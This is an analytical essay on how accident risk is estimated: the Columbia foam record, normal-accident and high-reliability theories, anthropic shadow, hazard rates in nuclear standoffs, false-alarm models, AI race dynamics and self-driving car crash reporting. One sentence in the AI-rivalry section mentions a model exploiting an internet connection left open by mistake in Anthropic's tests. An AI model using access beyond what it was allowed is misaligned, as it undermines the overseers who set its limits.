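On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's original specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris. Yet foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures exist, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The piece that hit Columbia came from the left "bipod ramp", a thick wedge of foam near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. Cameras had a good enough view of this ramp on 72 missions, and it lost foam on seven of them, including Columbia's last. NASA had noticed only four of the six earlier losses. The Board found the other two by having NASA review old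 pictures.

In October 2002 a chunk of foam from the same place hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's rocket boosters. At the review before the next flight, a manager pointed out on a slide that foam had not yet done dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight. Its calculation covered 61 flights, which left out three known losses, and treated both ramps as equally likely to shed, although the right one had never been seen to do so. The figure probably came from counting one loss among 122 ramps, which gives 99.2%. The Board estimated a loss on about one flight in ten.

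Even with the right trigger rate, 112 safe flights would have been poor evidence that losing foam from the ramp was harmless, because only six of them were known to have lost any there. If 39% of such losses destroyed the shuttle, there would still be a 5% chance of surviving six. The record was therefore compatible with a risk of nearly 4% per flight from this cause alone.

No safeguard had stopped the earlier pieces either. A thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's fragile heat shield, so its survival depended on where the debris went and how hard it struck. In December 1988, debris from a booster made 707 dents in Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later told the Board that the heat might otherwise have burned through. Mission control had asked that crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the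 shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia had no such arm in 2003, and managers declined to have the crew look for damage or to request pictures from elsewhere.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had gradually come to regard foam as a maintenance problem because shuttles kept landing successfully. The Board knew in hindsight which of the shuttle's many accepted problems had proved fatal. But some of the errors were visible beforehand, and anyone who checked the 99% figure in 2002 could have found the three losses it left out.

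### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of thought disagree about whether an organisation can reliably avoid such accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In *Normal Accidents*, he sorts technologies by two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that one failure leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow thought nuclear power stations and military early warning had both properties.

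Perrow argued that in such systems, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody planned for. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. In 1980, for example, NORAD had false alarms because a faulty chip corrupted messages that it sent only to check that its lines were working.

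Other researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) used fieldwork in American air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at a Californian power company to ask why these organisations were so much more reliable than theories of organisation would predict. The high-reliability school attributes this to leaders who put safety first, several people checking the same thing independently, and letting whoever is closest to a problem act without waiting for orders. Staff also train constantly and study their small errors. The school's researchers believe a well-designed organisation can, in Scott Sagan's words, "compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

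In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested the two theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured high-reliability theory, because the armed forces had large budgets, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. If they still had serious safety problems, organisations with fewer advantages could hardly expect to do better.

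Sagan's cases include the B-52 that crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The bomber was circling to watch the radar base there, so that SAC would know if an attack had destroyed it. Sagan pointed out that if one of its bombs had exploded, SAC could have lost contact with the base and the bomber together, which would have looked like an attack. The bomber was a backup meant to prevent a mistaken war, but it could have helped to cause one. He also found that the military learned poorly from near misses, since the test-tape mistake of 1962 happened again in 1979. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

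Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near misses could equally be evidence of luck or of a robust system. They think normal accident theory and high reliability theory both define their main terms too loosely to be tested. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as less complex, has a long history of deaths. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some technologies complex partly because he knew they had accidents.

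The high-reliability school has a similar problem. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. If so, its record doesn't show that people can run a tightly coupled system safely. Supporters of either theory can also explain away contrary evidence. After a long period without accidents, a normal-accident theorist can say that normal accidents are rare, and after a disaster, a high-reliability theorist can say that the organisation wasn't a high-reliability organisation.

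The absence of an accidental nuclear war barely helps to decide between the two theories, because it is almost equally probable under both. Sagan's findings about learning are more informative, because the high-reliability school expects organisations to learn from their near misses, yet the test-tape mistake happened again. His cases also show that backups can cause false alarms, but he can't establish from them that backups cause more trouble than they prevent, because an error that a backup catches may leave little trace in the archives. The record also includes successes, such as SAC's B-52s flying some 20 million miles on airborne alert around the Cuban missile crisis without a reported accident.

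### Histories without survivors

Sagan could study the Cuban missile crisis only because it did not end in a full-scale nuclear war. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, any historian looking back will find that it has never happened, however likely it was. The absence of such a catastrophe from the record might therefore seem to be no evidence of how likely it was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turn this worry into a formula. Suppose a catastrophe had a probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity had a probability Q of surviving it. The probability that it happened, given that people are here to ask, is

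PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues take an enormous volcanic eruption with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. The formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. Anyone who estimated the probability from the histories that survivors see would get this 9%, but the true figure is 5.5 times higher, at 50%. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. They call the range of catastrophes that observers cannot find in their own past the *anthropic shadow*. For example, geologists could not discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide hit the Earth in the last million years, because humans would not exist after such an impact.

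Their paper is mainly about natural disasters. The correction is much smaller for catastrophes that most people would survive. If the true probability of a nuclear war were 50% (P = 0.5) and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving one, the same formula would give an estimate of 47%. The true probability would be only about 6% higher than the estimate.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no such bias when people use the historical record to estimate catastrophic risks. The main problem with the shadow argument is that survival is itself evidence. If one world has a 2% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone and another has a 0.1% risk, the chance that anyone is left after 77 years is 21% in the first and 93% in the second. Survivors in either world are certain to find a clean record, but they also know that they survived, which was more than four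 times as likely in the safer world. Counting that fact gives exactly the same update as the ordinary Poisson calculation.

The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed being shot dead, but would still have good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

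The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* actually supports this reply. For N occasions on which a disaster could happen, each with probability α, and a probability β that a disaster is lethal, the chance of surviving with k disasters in the record is proportional to

α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

Lethality appears only in the last factor, which cancels when we compare two values of α using the same record and the same β. What remains is the ordinary calculation for k disasters on N occasions. The 9% in the volcano example is correct, but it measures something different, the probability that survivors have an eruption in their past.

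The reply is weaker if the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets. Some observers would then survive at almost any level of risk, and philosophers disagree about how much a person can infer from being one of them. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) use the Earth's formation date, rather than its survival alone, to estimate the maximum rate of catastrophes that destroy whole planets. If such catastrophes were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed rather late. From this they derive an upper limit of about one such catastrophe per billion years. No similar comparison is possible for nuclear war, because only one planet is known to have nuclear weapons.

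The 77 years without a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states can therefore count as ordinary evidence, though they are still consistent with a risk of up to 3.9% a year. The survivorship problem also affects near-miss records much less at the earlier steps of an accident. If the first two of three safeguards fail and the third holds, people survive to record it, so they can estimate how often false alarms occur and how far they usually get. The shadow argument matters most for the final step, such as whether a leader who believes a false warning would launch, and estimates of that rest largely on judgement anyway.

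## Whether accident risk rises the longer a standoff lasts

The estimates based on 77 years without a nuclear war treat each year as equally dangerous. People who warn about nuclear weapons, and more recently about AI, often assume instead that the danger builds up the longer rivals face each other. A *standoff* here is a lasting rivalry in which each side keeps running or advancing dangerous systems because the other does. The claim that accidents become more likely as a standoff goes on can mean that the total risk rises or that the risk in each new year rises, and these need different evidence.

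### Total risk and the hazard rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance of an accident per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The total risk is the chance of at least one accident over the whole period. If h₁ is the hazard rate in year one, h₂ in year two and so on, then

total risk = 1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …))

The total risk of an accident grows with each year a standoff lasts, even if each year is safer than the last, as long as the hazard rate stays above zero. Whether the hazard rate itself rises depends on how the standoff changes over time.

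| Hazard rate | Rate in year 50 | Total risk after 25 years | Total risk after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year throughout | 1% | 22% | 39% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year | 0.08% | 13% | 17% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by 5% a year | 11% | 38% | 88% |
| 0.5% a year, but 13% in years 10 and 30 | 0.5% | 22% | 39% |

In the second row, the yearly rates would never add up to more than 0.2, so the total risk would stay below about 18% even if the standoff lasted forever. A repeated risk eventually becomes a certainty only if its rate does not fall, or falls only slowly, and the argument people sometimes make that nuclear deterrence must eventually fail depends on this condition. For example, yearly rates of 1% in year one, half of 1% in year two, a third of 1% in year three and so on add up without limit, so an accident would eventually be certain.

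Two crisis years account for more than half of the risk in the last row, yet its totals are the same as the first row's, so a total can't show how the rate changed over time. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50%, counting wars that start from a crisis, a false alarm or a conventional war. That is close to Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year, since a constant rate of 1.05% a year adds up to 50% over 66 years, but neither figure shows whether the danger was growing.

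### Learning from accidents

The hazard rate should fall if people fix what went wrong. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, Reese's report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, describes how early bombers held a nuclear bomb in its rack with a safety pin. Crews took the pin out for take-off and landing so that they could drop the bomb in an emergency. With the pin out, a single fault in the rack could release the bomb, as happened in New Mexico in 1957 and South Carolina in 1958.

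After the South Carolina accident, the Air Force ordered crews to lock their bombs in with a pin. According to the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), this made accidental drops less likely but increased the danger if the aircraft crashed. Engineers later reduced both dangers by replacing the pin with a lock that the crew could open from the cockpit and that stayed shut if it failed.

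Newer weapons also have strong links and weak links. A strong link is a switch that closes only when it receives a particular signal, which a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the detonator needs and that fails early in a fire or crash. The weak link should fail before the heat can force the strong link closed, leaving the bomb unable to detonate.

Retiring dangerous equipment can lower the accident rate too, but it can't explain why the listed accidents involving the B-47 bomber stopped. The B-47 was involved in eight of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list, more than any other aircraft or missile. All eight happened between March 1956 and November 1958, and the bomber flew until 1965. Better procedures may have helped, or crews may have carried fewer bombs.

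### Complacency, wear and new equipment

Success can also make people careless. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 when hot gas escaped past rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to a seal in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers gradually came to accept such damage because shuttles kept returning safely. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA's treatment of Columbia's foam followed the same pattern.

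If Vaughan is right, the hazard rate climbs during a run of successes and drops after an accident, when people become frightened again, so it depends more on the time since the last accident than on the age of the programme. The shuttle had too few accidents to confirm this. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, which is compatible with a rate that is constant, falling or rising between accidents.

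Accident risk might rise during a long standoff because equipment wears out. The Center for Defense Information warned in 1981 that the seals on America's Titan II missiles were corroding with age and leaking more often. The Air Force had disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979, but without a count for earlier years, that figure can't show an increase. The worst Titan accident, a silo fire that killed 53 people in Arkansas, happened in 1965, when the missiles had been in service for two years. The 1980 Titan explosion began when a repairman dropped a wrench socket, which punctured a fuel tank.

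Equipment typically fails often when new, less in midlife and more again as parts wear out, a pattern engineers call a bathtub curve. The radar that registered the moon as missiles in 1960 was new, and so were the satellites that caused the false alarm in the Soviet warning system in 1983. If both sides in a standoff keep replacing their systems, the failure rate may never fall far below its high early level.

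New weapons can also make accidents more severe. Crews kept the nuclear material for early American bombs in a separate capsule until they needed it. Later bombs had the material sealed inside, so they were ready for use, but a crash could spread plutonium. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the probability of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive. The accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule involved sealed weapons.

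More rivals mean more places where an accident can start. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American campaign group, reported that China's military had begun to argue for putting its nuclear weapons on alert and building a system to detect incoming missiles. The group expected this to increase the risk of a mistaken launch. Any increase would come from having another country that could launch on a false alarm, and it would also have occurred if China had made these changes in 1970. Of the mechanisms discussed here, only wear and complacency result from the passage of time itself.

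### How a crisis changes the evidence leaders need

A crisis raises the hazard rate for a time, partly because officers need less evidence to believe an attack is under way. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD judged warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (general information about whether an attack was likely). Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one false alarm from a satellite or radar could be enough to produce high confidence.

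NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors. In a nuclear crisis, it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as evidence of attack. A radar failure that would normally just have been repaired could therefore have counted towards a decision to launch.

Crises don't obviously become more common as a standoff ages. Barrett and colleagues list three periods in which American forces were at alert level DEFCON 3 or above, in 1962, 1973 and 2001. The gaps between them get longer, but three alerts are too few to establish a trend, and the third followed a terrorist attack.

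### The overlapping-alarm model

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated how likely a dangerous false alarm would be during a crisis. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt *launch-on-warning*, firing when warned of an attack, before any missiles landed. Using NORAD's false alarm data, they concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

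In their model, alarms arrive at random and officers need a varying amount of time to resolve each one. An alarm is dangerous if it outlasts the time leaders have to decide. Suppose each of two countries has x alarms a day, officers take y minutes on average to resolve one, and leaders have w minutes. If the resolution times are exponentially distributed, the chance of at least one dangerous alarm in t days is

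1 − e^(−2 × x × t × e^(−w/y))

Barrett and colleagues later built on this model. With their resolution times, 1.4% of alarms take longer to resolve than a decision time of 15 minutes. The alarm rates below are the lowest and highest in their American data, applied to both countries.

| Length of crisis | Chance of a dangerous alarm, at 43 alarms a year | At 255 alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 4% | 22% |
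| 30 days | 9% | 44% |
| 60 days | 18% | 68% |

The chance of an accident grows because a longer crisis gives false alarms more time to occur. But the model assumes a constant daily hazard rate, about 1.9% in the right-hand column, so the thirtieth day is no more dangerous than the first. Real officers might get tired after a month on high alert, or they might get better at spotting false alarms.

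Leaders could also do better by waiting for a second kind of sensor. Under the policy of *launch-under-attack*, both satellites and radars must indicate an attack, so two independent false alarms would have to overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each produce 100 false alarms a year and that each alarm lasts 3.5 minutes. A radar alarm overlaps a satellite alarm if it starts within 3.5 minutes before or after it, a window of 7 minutes. The expected number of overlaps is

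100 × 100 × 7 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.13 a year

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. That is one overlap every seven or eight years, and the two alarms would also have to show roughly the same attack. If a single sensor were enough and leaders had 15 minutes, the same 200 alarms would include nearly three dangerous ones a year. Overlaps are rare but sensitive to the alarm rate, because doubling the number of alarms on both systems quadruples them. A common cause, such as a research rocket that both kinds of sensor really do detect, would also make overlaps far more frequent than this calculation suggests.

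Barrett and colleagues point out that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur, so their 50% chance of a dangerous alarm applies to a single crisis, not a year. If a crisis occurred once every 50 years, there would be one dangerous alarm per century on average, and leaders might still decide not to launch.

The alarm rate rose during the standoff. NORAD's count of display conferences on possible threats grew every year, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, a sixfold increase. But threat assessment conferences, which were more serious, became rarer, with two in each of 1978, 1979 and 1980 and none in the next three years. Whether danger appears to have risen therefore depends on which type of conference is counted.

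### A trend test on 32 accidents

The Pentagon's list of nuclear weapons accidents covers 31 years of the Cold War, so it offers a chance to look for a trend. If accidents happen at a constant rate, their dates should be scattered evenly over the period, and the average date should be close to the middle. The Laplace test measures how far the average is from the middle, compared with what chance would produce. For n accidents in a period of T years,

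U = (average date − midpoint) ÷ (T ÷ √(12n))

According to *Point events*, from the Natural History Museum, University of Oslo, a positive U indicates a rising rate and a negative U a falling one. If the rate is constant, U roughly follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value beyond about 2 in either direction would occur only about one time in twenty.

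One entry on the list is dated only "Spring 1968", and its details are classified. The Center for Defense Information thought it was probably the submarine Scorpion, last heard from on 21 May 1968, so that date is used here. The average date of the 32 accidents is then February 1960, about 5.4 years before the midpoint of the period from 1950 to 1980. Dividing that difference by 31 ÷ √384, or 1.58 years, gives U = −3.4. If the accident rate were constant, a value this far from zero would occur less than once in a thousand times.

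This looks like strong evidence that accidents became rarer as the standoff went on, but the result depends on the period.

| Period | Accidents | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1980 | 32 | −3.4 |
| 1950–1968 | 31 | −0.1 |
| 1951–1968 | 26 | +1.1 |
| 1956–1968 | 26 | −1.8 |

Nearly all of the decline comes from the quiet years after 1968. The accident rate had no overall trend between 1950 and 1968 but varied widely, with five accidents in 1950, none in the next five years, 17 from 1956 to 1961 and nine from 1962 to 1968. The test can miss a rise followed by a fall, because the two cancel out in the average date. Someone who picks the period after seeing the dates can also find either a rise or a decline.

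The end of airborne alert is the most obvious reason for the drop in nuclear weapons accidents after 1968. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, Air Force aircraft had 25 such accidents between February 1950 and January 1968, and the most harrowing involved B-52s on airborne alert. Ending those flights removed much of the exposure, so the number of accidents might have fallen without any change in the rate per flight.

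Some of the drop reflects learning from the accidents at Palomares and Thule, but the Pentagon also cited the rising cost of keeping bombers in the air and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack. It might well have cut the flights even if there had been no accidents.

Measuring exposure by the number of warheads gives a different result. The United States had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and about 31,000 in the mid-1960s. The five accidents in 1950 amount to one for every 60 warheads, while the six from 1964 to 1966 amount to about one per year for every 15,000 warheads. The apparent improvement is enormous, but warhead count is a poor measure of exposure because a warhead stored in a bunker has little chance of being in an aircraft accident. Hours flown with a bomb on board would be a much better measure, but the list doesn't include them.

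The list also grew over time, from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, as Maggelet and Oskins (2014) point out in *How Many Broken Arrows?*. They note that the list omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. Adding these would barely affect the test, moving U from −0.1 to about +0.3 for the years to 1968 and leaving it at −3.4 for the whole period. Missing accidents from the early 1950s could matter more, because reporting rules then varied between the services, as the Pentagon admitted.

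The list's end date is a bigger problem. Researchers compiled the list in the winter of 1980–81, and its 32nd entry is an explosion in September 1980. If the Pentagon had stopped at the end of 1979, the last eleven years would contain no accidents. Treating the list as a complete record up to 2026 would lower U to about −7, mostly because nobody has added any later accidents.

### Why duration is hard to study directly

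No published study appears to have measured whether accidents become more frequent as a standoff goes on. Wallace and colleagues varied the length of a crisis but kept the daily hazard constant, and Barrett and colleagues also assumed constant rates of false alarms. Because these rates were assumed, neither study can show whether the real rates change during a standoff.

Research on long rivalries mostly concerns deliberate conflict. The political scientists Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz found that a small number of enduring rivalries accounted for about half of the wars between states since 1816. They counted a rivalry as enduring only if it included repeated military disputes (at least six over at least 20 years), so their finding doesn't mean that an extra decade of rivalry makes war more likely. It also provides very little evidence about accidents.

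Even with dozens of nuclear standoffs to compare, researchers would face a selection problem. Suppose half of all standoffs have a constant hazard rate of 5% a year and the other half 0.5%. At the start, the average rate is 2.75%. After 50 years, most of the more dangerous standoffs have had an accident, and the average rate among the standoffs that haven't is 0.9%. The hazard rate would seem to fall by two thirds even though no standoff had become safer.

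### Duration and intensity

How fiercely rivals compete may matter more than how long they compete. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, crises are rare but account for half of the risk, so one day of crisis is as dangerous as about 600 ordinary days, and a month of crisis adds as much risk as 50 years of calm.

Leaders can intensify a standoff on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can credibly make an accidental war somewhat more likely, for example by sending armed ships to confront its opponent's, and wait for the opponent to back down. A government that uses this tactic, called *brinkmanship*, chooses to risk an accident even if it doesn't intend one.

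Robert Powell turned this idea into formal models in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). A simplified version shows how much risk a government would accept. Suppose winning a dispute is worth V to it, backing down is worth nothing and a nuclear war would cost it D. It gains on average from standing firm as long as the chance of war is below

V ÷ (V + D)

If winning is worth 1 and war is worth -99, the government would accept a risk of up to 1%. If the dispute were worth three times as much, it would accept nearly 3%. The length of the rivalry doesn't appear in the formula. In Powell's models, if each government knew how much risk the other would accept, the less determined one would back down at once and neither would run any risk. A long standoff might therefore become safer as rivals learn each other's limits, until new leaders or a new kind of dispute makes those limits uncertain again.

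*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster.

The teams also differ in *enmity*, which measures how much they mind another team winning safely. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team doesn't care who wins. If all the capabilities are public, the leading team chooses

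safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 60%. If the leader chose more safety than the formula allows, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

This model doesn't include time either. A longer race would be more dangerous if it let the second team catch up, and safer if it gave rivals time to become less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, whereas in Powell's models more information reduces the danger. A leader who doesn't know that a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners. So even if rivals do learn about each other during a long standoff, the effect on safety depends on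 what they learn and whether they are racing or trying to make each other back down.

### The AI rivalry

AI developers are in a standoff in the sense that each can say it must keep advancing because others will. This standoff changes much faster than the nuclear one. A developer may replace a model within months, so lessons about the behaviour of one model may not apply to the next. Fixing the internet connection that a configuration mistake left open in Anthropic's tests should help whatever model is running, but training one model not to exploit such a connection might not help with the next.

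Exposure also changes quickly. If developers double the number of agent runs each year and cut the incident rate per run by a third, the yearly number of incidents still grows by a third. Companies could then accurately say that each run had become safer, while their critics could accurately say that the hazard per year had risen. Developers would have to halve the rate every year to keep the yearly number of incidents constant.

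In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang explicitly compare AI competition between states to nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state close to building an AI far more capable than humans would threaten its rivals so severely that they would sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres away from cities and agree on which steps would provoke which response.

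In this standoff, a false alarm would be a mistaken belief that a rival was about to succeed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would struggle to tell whether a rival was that close. They can count chips and data centres, but an important advance may come from a better method, which satellites can't detect. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, have also questioned how stable such a standoff would be.

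In an AI race, intelligence agencies might have weeks to check a suspicion, whereas NORAD's officers had minutes in 1980. The extra time helps only if leaders are willing to use it. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate, but a state that waits too long in an AI race might have nothing left to retaliate with.

The risk in such a standoff would probably rise as AI approached the level that rivals feared, so it would seem to grow with time itself. A pause in development that both sides could verify would separate the effect of time from that of AI progress. The standoff would last longer, but each side would have less reason to attack the other's data centres or cut corners on safety, at least until one suspected the other of cheating.

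## What self-driving car reports show about comparing companies

Self-driving cars have the longest record of mandatory incident reports of any AI product. California has collected reports from their developers since 2014, and the US government since 2021. The companies compete and build similar products, so their reports are a good test of whether incident data can show whose system is safer.

Compulsory reports cover far more self-driving car incidents than news reports do. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 75 such incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. Federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024 alone contain 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on.

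### Disengagements in California

Companies often test their cars on Californian roads with a safety driver at the wheel. A *disengagement* is when the driver takes control because the technology fails or because of some other concern. Each year, companies must report their disengagements and test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). For years, journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

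Companies had to report when a human driver took over for safety reasons, but each company decided which takeovers counted. Google, whose project became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to judge what the car would have done alone. Apple at first reported nearly every takeover, about 76,000 in 24,600 miles up to June 2018. It then counted only "important" ones and reported 28 in the next 56,000 miles. Its average distance between reported takeovers rose from a third of a mile to 2,000 miles, and hardly any of that increase can have come from better driving.

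Routes can reverse a ranking even if everyone uses the same definition. In this invented example, both companies drive 100,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| City disengagements per 1,000 miles | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Suburban miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Suburban disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.91 | 0.38 |

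Company A's cars need half as many takeovers as Company B's on each kind of road, but they look more than twice as bad overall because A does most of its testing in the city, where takeovers are more common. Ranking companies by their overall takeover rate could also make testing more dangerous, since a safety driver who hesitates to take over improves the company's figure.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It counts more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Companies don't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which lets them serve the public. A successful company's cars therefore stop appearing in the disengagement record once they serve the public under that permit.

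In April 2026 California adopted new rules that require companies to report system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The February proposal defined hard braking as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A computer can apply that definition the same way to every company's cars. Hard-braking rates will still depend partly on each company's routes, because some roads give any driver more reasons to brake.

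### The federal crash reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). This Standing General Order covers *automated driving systems*, which are meant to do all the driving within set conditions, and *driver assistance systems*, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched itself off before the crash.

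NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently with effect from 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* sets out what changed:

| Event | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Death or trip to hospital | Report within 1 day | Report within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 1 day if involved | Within 5 days if struck |
| Airbag goes off | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
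| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days, both kinds of system | Within 5 days, automated driving only |
| Any other crash, automated driving only | Monthly | Monthly, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something |

If another driver lightly scrapes a parked robotaxi, the operator no longer has to report it. The number of reports per mile should therefore drop in mid-2025 even if the cars drive no better. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the change to the rules for driver assistance systems. Makers of these systems no longer have to report a crash that wrecks the car if no airbag opens, nobody goes to hospital and no pedestrian or cyclist is hit.

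The order also requires a report only when a company learns of a crash, and some companies learn of far more than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Robotaxi operators monitor their own fleets closely. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, so a manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

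In the first ten months of reporting, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver assistance crashes. Tesla's cars send the company data after a crash, so its large share can't show by itself that its system was worse than other companies'. If two manufacturers' cars each had 100 reportable crashes, but one company detected 90 through its data link and the other learned of 20 from customers, the first would look more than four times as dangerous.

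Companies can also leave things out of a report. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

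### The missing miles

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from its data alone. In 2026 it declined to add mileage or near misses to its crash-reporting order, arguing that more data would burden companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA doesn't need mileage for that purpose, since one report of a car steering into oncoming traffic is reason enough to investigate. But readers who see a table of crashes by company may use it to compare the companies' safety, which they can't do reliably without mileage.

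*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) shows how much work even a limited comparison takes. Two of the three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The team began with 1,692 federal records and removed updates and duplicates, which left 977 incidents. General Motors and Cruise, for example, had both reported each Cruise crash. The team then excluded cases on private property, under manual control or without a real collision, such as a car running over small debris. That left 736 crashes.

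Most of these crashes were trivial. The researchers read every description and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. That 22% consisted of 89 crashes involving Waymo cars, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Of those companies, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and only for cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Zoox's lower count could therefore mean that its cars are safer or that they drove fewer miles.

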